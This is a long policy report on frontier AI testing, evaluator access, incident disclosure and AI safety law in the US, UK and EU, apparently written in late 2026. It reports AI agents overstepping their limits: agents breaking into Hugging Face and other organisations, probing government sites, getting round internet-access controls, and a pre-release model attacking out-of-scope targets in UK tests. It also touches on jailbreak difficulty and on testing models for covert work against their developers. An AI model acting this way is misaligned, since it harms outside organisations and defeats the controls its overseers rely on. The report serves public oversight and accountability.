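In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements and to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the President's new order. The testing continued. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes the instructions to a struggle inside the administration. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and his allies wanted security officials to have more say over testing, while other officials thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

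No one has reported that the companies asked the government to withhold information from the public. OpenAI was pressing officials to preserve CAISI and had published a proposal to give it more money and responsibility. The models of free riding don't cover the way the US arrangement weakened, because the developers kept participating while the government withdrew the information that outsiders could use.

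The cyber-testing framework that the order called for was ready by early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their own models. A White House official would not immediately say what the tests measured or how results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or reveal whether a company took part.

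OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". The public knows about that review because he chose to mention it. If a developer says nothing, customers can't tell whether it refused the test, failed it or passed it. Restaurants in Los Angeles benefited from the same confusion when they didn't display their hygiene grades.

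CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that officials pushed out Collin Burns in April after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November the head of its parent institute was also serving as acting director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

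Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but if the centre reports to the White House in private and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether someone has changed its conclusions.

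The centre still publishes some of what it learns from testing frontier models, but as general advice that doesn't name the models. In October, it and two other agencies published voluntary practices for handling agent incidents, which drew partly on its testing experience, according to ExecutiveGov. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the administration set for the White House Accord's signers in December, and none was for publishing government test results.

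Developers may also become warier of this arrangement. In June, SAN reports, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, which showed that the government that receives a model for testing can also restrict its sale. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might plan their releases differently if they feared that security officials would slow them down. American aviation solved a similar problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA, which can't punish pilots. CAISI was more like NASA in this respect when it was a civilian testing unit that answered only to the Commerce Department.

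### Britain's testers

The British arrangement began badly but has led to more published material. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but they soon disagreed with the new UK AISI about what this meant. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen after a bad result. In April, Politico reported that the institute still lacked pre-release access to most of the leading models, and that only Google DeepMind had offered anything close to it.

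The summit had left nearly all of the six questions open, so nobody had broken a precise promise. Access improved once the institutes and the companies worked through those questions. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was getting harder. The time experts needed to find a general method of extracting help with biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

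UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

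These percentages describe the model without its full protection, in an artificial setting, so they don't measure how often the released product would misbehave for customers. But the case shows that a tester with no legal power can test a model before release and publish an alarming result. OpenAI allowed this even though the finding reflected badly on the company.

The finding was published on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Voluntary testing had given OpenAI a chance to act on the finding before release, but customers and lawmakers read about it afterwards.

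Britain's record makes it hard to blame the American institute's silence on the agreements being voluntary, since developers can refuse either institute. The British institute has about eight times the budget, and its government lets it publish. But it has less to bargain with than the American one because most of the companies it tests are based in the United States. A future British government could also order its testers to be quiet, as the White House did.

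### Sharing between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but got more answers wrong.

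The exercise was useful partly because each company had designed tests for its own models' weaknesses and could now see whether those tests revealed anything about the other company's models. But the companies tested models that were already on sale. Waiting until then kept each company from learning what the other was about to launch. The published exchange also involved only two companies, so it isn't evidence of what the rest of the industry does.

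A broader agreement covers information rather than access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such an agreement resolves some of the legal doubts that keep competitors from talking to one another, but it does less to motivate a company to warn its rivals.

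The forum's members exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't tell how much they share, who provides it, or how well their agreement is working. An inspector general counted what was shared through the government's cyber-threat system, but nobody outside the industry has done the same for the forum.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, an idea Demis Hassabis had proposed in July. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to Rubio-Licht, the talks began before the worst of that month's alarm. Elon Musk went further and called for the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test one another's models before release. His plan would require companies to give rivals their unreleased models,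 which OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided doing in 2025.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most changes since September concern *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work within a company for weeks or months. They address a weakness in ordinary testing. Someone who sees only a finished model can learn what it does in a test, but can't easily find out how the developer trained it or whether it misbehaved inside the company.

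The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed the limits of occasional visits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

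In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

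METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Because these arrangements differ so much, readers of an evaluation need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

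Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a sensible reason for relying on evaluators instead of publishing everything. Some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the company lets a trusted outsider see it and publish a reasoned conclusion. Because the public then has to trust the outsider, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

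OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR is to assess the alignment and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
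- Transluce is to look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire is to analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and to publish what it finds.

Goodfire's role resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's, though it may still catch faults that the others miss.

The terms differ most clearly between METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, each of which involves six people.

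| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal information | Tools and systems close to those of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues who work on alignment | OpenAI approves staff in advance and joins the loop if others make contact |
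| Publishing | No prior approval | Two reports; nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Cuts to reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can explain cuts and dispute them in public | Apollo can explain how cuts and refusals limit its conclusions |

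Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, offer real protection. OpenAI can't remove a conclusion just because it dislikes it, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. During its four months, the team will be able to test models that aren't available to the public.

The restriction on conversations is harder to defend. If an engineer has noticed that a monitoring tool often fails, but OpenAI hasn't approved that engineer to speak, Apollo's team won't know to ask about it, and the engineer can't raise it in any detail without OpenAI finding out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at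 all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also provides for settling disputes and for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. In the announcement, OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve individual team members.

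Altman promised employee-like access, but the November terms don't provide it. OpenAI can fairly be criticised for this, even though it had no legal duty to admit anyone and four capable organisations will now see more of its work than outsiders usually do. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator. That commitment was weaker than the one Altman had made two months before, and easier to meet.

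Anthropic's arrangement has already had some effect on public debate. In early November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reports that it led some people in the field to call for regulation. Companies don't usually volunteer findings that prompt calls to regulate them. But METR still depends on being invited back, as do the evaluators at OpenAI. A partial remedy could be for evaluators to agree on minimum terms, perhaps through the industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. This would make it harder for a company to choose whichever evaluator accepted the least access.

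### System cards and the transparency index

System cards are the form of sharing that most people can read, and the easiest to check for lateness. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it on 16 April, 22 days later. In 2023, Google had promised the White House to report on every significant new model it released. Google argued that the first release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model internally.

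The argument has some merit, since companies do learn about a model's faults from early users, but the risk to the public begins when people can use the model, whatever the company calls that stage. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April for a different reason, saying the model was not at the frontier. Each company could classify a release as one its promise did not cover, without denying the promise.

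A card published on time can also contain little information. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including how they built them and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

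The index rose and then fell, but the 18-point drop exaggerates the change in companies' conduct, because Stanford's researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies. Some questions concern training data or the labour behind it, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The index is better evidence that companies can disclose far more than most do. IBM's score, in particular, makes it hard to argue that disclosing this much would ruin a business, although IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and so has fewer secrets to protect.

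### How quickly developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents reached systems that their developers had not meant them to access. These incidents tested whether companies would share bad news that could lead to lawsuits. Two delays matter in each case, the time before the developer learned of the event and the time from then until the public did. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from reports by Anadolu Agency, the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

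| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, late July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Not clear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | Not clear | By 25 September | OpenAI |
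| An OpenAI agent in training got round limits on internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

OpenAI told the public within about ten days of learning that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The worrying delay came earlier, because OpenAI didn't learn this until a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. That delay could have been much longer if the agents had broken into a company that didn't notice.

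The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, at least three months before the public heard of them. It isn't clear when Anthropic found out, so the delay may reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. In its favour, Anthropic announced the incidents itself.

According to ITPro, the Hugging Face disclosure set off a wave of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. Companies seem to have found it easier to come forward once a rival had, or perhaps riskier to stay silent once reporters were looking. Under either explanation, a victim's willingness to speak up would be an important part of a system that nominally relies on developers.

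The table lists only incidents that became public, so it can't show how often developers don't disclose them. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that figure, and the state may be counting events too minor for a company to announce. But even if only 20 of the 80 were serious, many of those 20 would still be missing from the public record.

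The federal practices published in October encourage developers to watch for unexpected activity, to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and to notify the government. The advice about watching may matter as much as the advice about reporting, because a reporting deadline that started when OpenAI discovered its agents' role would not have begun until 20 July, after the victim had made the attack public.

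## What does the law now require of AI developers, and has it changed what they do?

On 1 January 2026, California became the first American state to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

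The three state laws, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and a frontier developer as "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

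| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the largest models, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
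| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
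| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The state emergency agency, the attorney general and an auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Most duties January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 |

The penalty clauses in the three state laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report about it and notify the state of critical incidents, but those clauses set no fine if it doesn't.

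### Setting a standard or enforcing a promise

A law can set a safety standard itself. It might require every developer to use a given method to test how much its models help with biological weapons, and forbid the release of any model that scores above a given level. A law can also require each company to publish its own standard and penalise the company for breaking it.

A common standard treats all companies alike, but officials have to know what to require and may have to rewrite the standard as models change. Enforcing companies' own promises draws on what developers know about their models, but it lets each company decide how strict its duty is.

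SB 53 mostly enforces companies' own promises. For a large developer it works as follows:

1. The developer writes a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights.
2. It publishes the framework and must follow it.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve for this.
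4. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.
5. If it breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement about it, the attorney general can sue.

None of these steps includes a minimum test or a level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will spend 30 days testing every model before release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both release a model after two days of testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while a developer in California must describe only how it "approaches" them.

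A developer can also change its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve the justification. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. It had written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company with separate documents can try to keep its most ambitious promises out of the one the state can enforce.

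Critics have concentrated on the lack of a common standard. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as providing "disclosure of intentions" and notes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, included bans on deployment, compulsory audits and a dedicated regulatory board. That description slightly understates the law, because developers must carry out the intentions they disclose. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law holds companies to their commitments, but objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether they comply. It expects the attorney general to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

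SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. An engineer with other duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* is more favourable, arguing that annual reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports amount to continuing oversight. This is fair, and the quarterly summaries deserve more attention than they get, because they cover models that a company uses internally and may never release. But Brookings also describes the law as creating a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Although the legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend on developers "taking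 due care", the operative sections don't require any particular level of care.

### Would the law have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53's reporting duty applies only to a "critical safety incident", which has four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
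- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Nobody reported injuries or losses on that scale from the Hugging Face break-in, so the first three forms don't seem to apply. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute at length whether they did. The same is true of the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations.

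If the attack did count, California's law gave OpenAI until 4 August to report it to the state, because the company learned of its agents' probable role on 20 July. That deadline fell 19 days after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. The 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it completes an internal investigation to report.

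A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would remove most of the doubt. It uses nearly the same four forms but does not require death or injury, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical incident. But officials might then receive many reports of trivial cases.

### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

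In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This creates a register of developers rather than a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office doesn't judge the model. The payments give the office funding that doesn't depend on the state's annual budget. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has no comparable source of funding.

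Illinois goes furthest of the three. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

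These terms are much firmer than those of the White House Accord, which doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. But developers still choose their own auditors, and an auditor's main job is to compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework. Of the two invented developers above, the one with the empty promise would pass such an audit. The chemical industry's certification audits had a similar weakness. But the Illinois law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an auditor there at least has to check what the developer did as well as whether it had a procedure.

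The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which passed the state's House unanimously and was opposed by only five senators, all Republicans. A company that already publishes a framework and admits outside evaluators gives up little by supporting a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

California legislators have also considered how to organise independent checks. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that obtained it would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Critics worried that the private bodies would compete for customers by being lenient, and that injured people would find it harder to win compensation.

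AB 1405, another bill from 2025, would have set up a public register where AI auditors enrol and where people can report auditors' misconduct, along with rules against conflicts of interest. Such a register would help in a state that required audits, because nobody yet licenses AI auditors as states license accountants, but it wouldn't make any developer hire an auditor.

### Europe's duties and its optional code

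The EU's AI Act sets more of the standard itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

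These duties apply regardless of what a company has promised. A developer whose framework didn't mention adversarial testing would still have to do it. But the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, so companies needed more detail.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to supply that detail. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a developer writes a framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, brings in independent evaluators. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

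Signing the code is optional, but complying with the Act is not. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, divided the large developers as follows:

| Position in August 2025 | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | By following the code, which the AI Office monitors |
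| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | By the code on safety, and by other adequate means on transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other adequate means throughout |

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta can therefore assess its models in a different way, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its way is good enough. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that signs the code but ignores it can still be in breach of the Act.

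The code is voluntary, but a firm that declines to sign it must still comply with the law. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to join a scheme, refusing was attractive if a mandate was unlikely to follow. Here the mandate already exists, so a company gains little by refusing. This probably explains why so many large developers signed, as it did with Britain's climate agreements. The code is therefore a poor example of what companies will accept without a legal mandate.

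The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. None of these American state laws gives officials comparable powers over models. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

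### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Several proposals in Congress would go beyond state laws. Congress had passed none of them by late November 2026, according to a survey by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair released earlier. Under the bill, developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for those frameworks.

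The bill would also require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

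The bill uses "adequate" in an unusual sense: a developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard at least applies to everyone, but two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because the benefits and the chance of catastrophe are both guesses.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. They could not deploy a model without taking part, and the text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would require developers to participate, but it would not make release depend on a good result. The American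 AI Security Act, with its NSA reviews, comes closer to making release depend on the result.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to introduce these proposals again.

Federal legislation could also remove state protections. A valid federal law overrides, or *pre-empts*, a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect a few weeks later as planned.

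People who want one national rule disagree about what it should contain. Complying with one set of duties would cost developers less than complying with several, and national companies could reasonably object if states imposed incompatible requirements. So far the states have mostly avoided this by copying one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on published frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that Congress might adopt SB 53 as the national standard. If that standard also blocked stricter state laws, Illinois could lose its audit requirement.

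The states have prepared for a federal rule in different ways. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to their own rules, and a developer may then follow it instead. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. A developer that opts for a designated federal document and then fails to meet it breaks state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on that developer under state law, if the guidance was strict enough to qualify.

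### Early evidence on compliance

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine model providers four months earlier. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away.

Publication is the simplest duty to check. Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and the timing makes the law the obvious cause. This is weak evidence that the law changed conduct, though, because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, as the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments did too. The law will have had more effect on a company that had nothing to publish or that might otherwise have withdrawn its framework.

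Late system cards, such as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are a better test of whether the law has changed what developers do, because SB 53 requires a report by the time a model is deployed. OpenAI said it released GPT-4.1 without a card because the model wasn't at the frontier. That reason would no longer be enough on its own, because the law defines frontier models by computing power. A company could still argue, as Google did, that a release was "experimental", since the law exempts releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

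An early dispute under SB 53 was over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with a high level of hacking ability, and the group argued that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

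Before 2026, this dispute would have concerned only OpenAI's reputation. Under SB 53, the company had to answer an accusation that it had broken the law. But the Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court, because only the attorney general can. OpenAI's defence also shows how an ambiguous framework protects the company that wrote it.

No court has ruled on the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI, so it doesn't count as a penalty. Outsiders can't tell whether SB 53's reports helped the state find any of the incidents it alleges, because California exempts those reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, starting in 2027. Until the first summary is published, the public has no official count of them.

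*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Ten months after the law took effect, the report was also still discussing how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its view of the law is generally favourable, and its writers are close to the subject. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

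It is much harder to establish whether developers behave more safely. SB 53 was in force when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations, so it did not prevent every serious failure, though no one can know how many there would have been without it. Both companies also paused some of their work that summer while the law was in force, but SB 53 did not require a pause unless a company had promised one in its framework.

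Researchers will struggle to separate the law's effect from everything else that happened in 2026. Nearly every large developer does business in both California and Europe, so there is no comparison group like the chemical firms outside Responsible Care. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but too few companies are near it for a reliable result. The Illinois audits may eventually help, because each will produce a published report of a company's material departures from its duties. But there will be no earlier audit to compare the first one with, so evidence of a trend is unlikely before 2029.

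## What can go wrong with a mandate, and which designs reduce the damage?

A developer can ignore a useless test in a voluntary scheme, but if a law requires the test, every developer has to run it and the public may trust the result. Part of the disagreement about the White House Accord is over how much this risk should worry us.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, he likes that it is flexible and doesn't require companies to use government-licensed auditors. He also thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. He is less sure that the Accord will last.

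Wheeler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a centrist think-tank, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An earlier Brookings article, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), urged governments to accept AI executives' offer of common standards, provided that civil society had a say and governments could enforce the standards.

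If Londono is right about the FTC, the Accord has more legal force than its critics think. But the FTC would have to show that a company had deceived people, and the signatories wrote only that they "believe each company should implement" the controls. A former official who negotiated security agreements for the US government writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove such a statement false. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first deception. It normally has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it.

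### Immature tests and outdated rules

Wheeler's position depends on governments having a standard worth enforcing. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) doubt that anyone has one yet. Two of them have been senior AI officials, one at the NSA and one at NIST. They point out that models soon reach top scores on existing tests, that testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a model once its developer has changed it.

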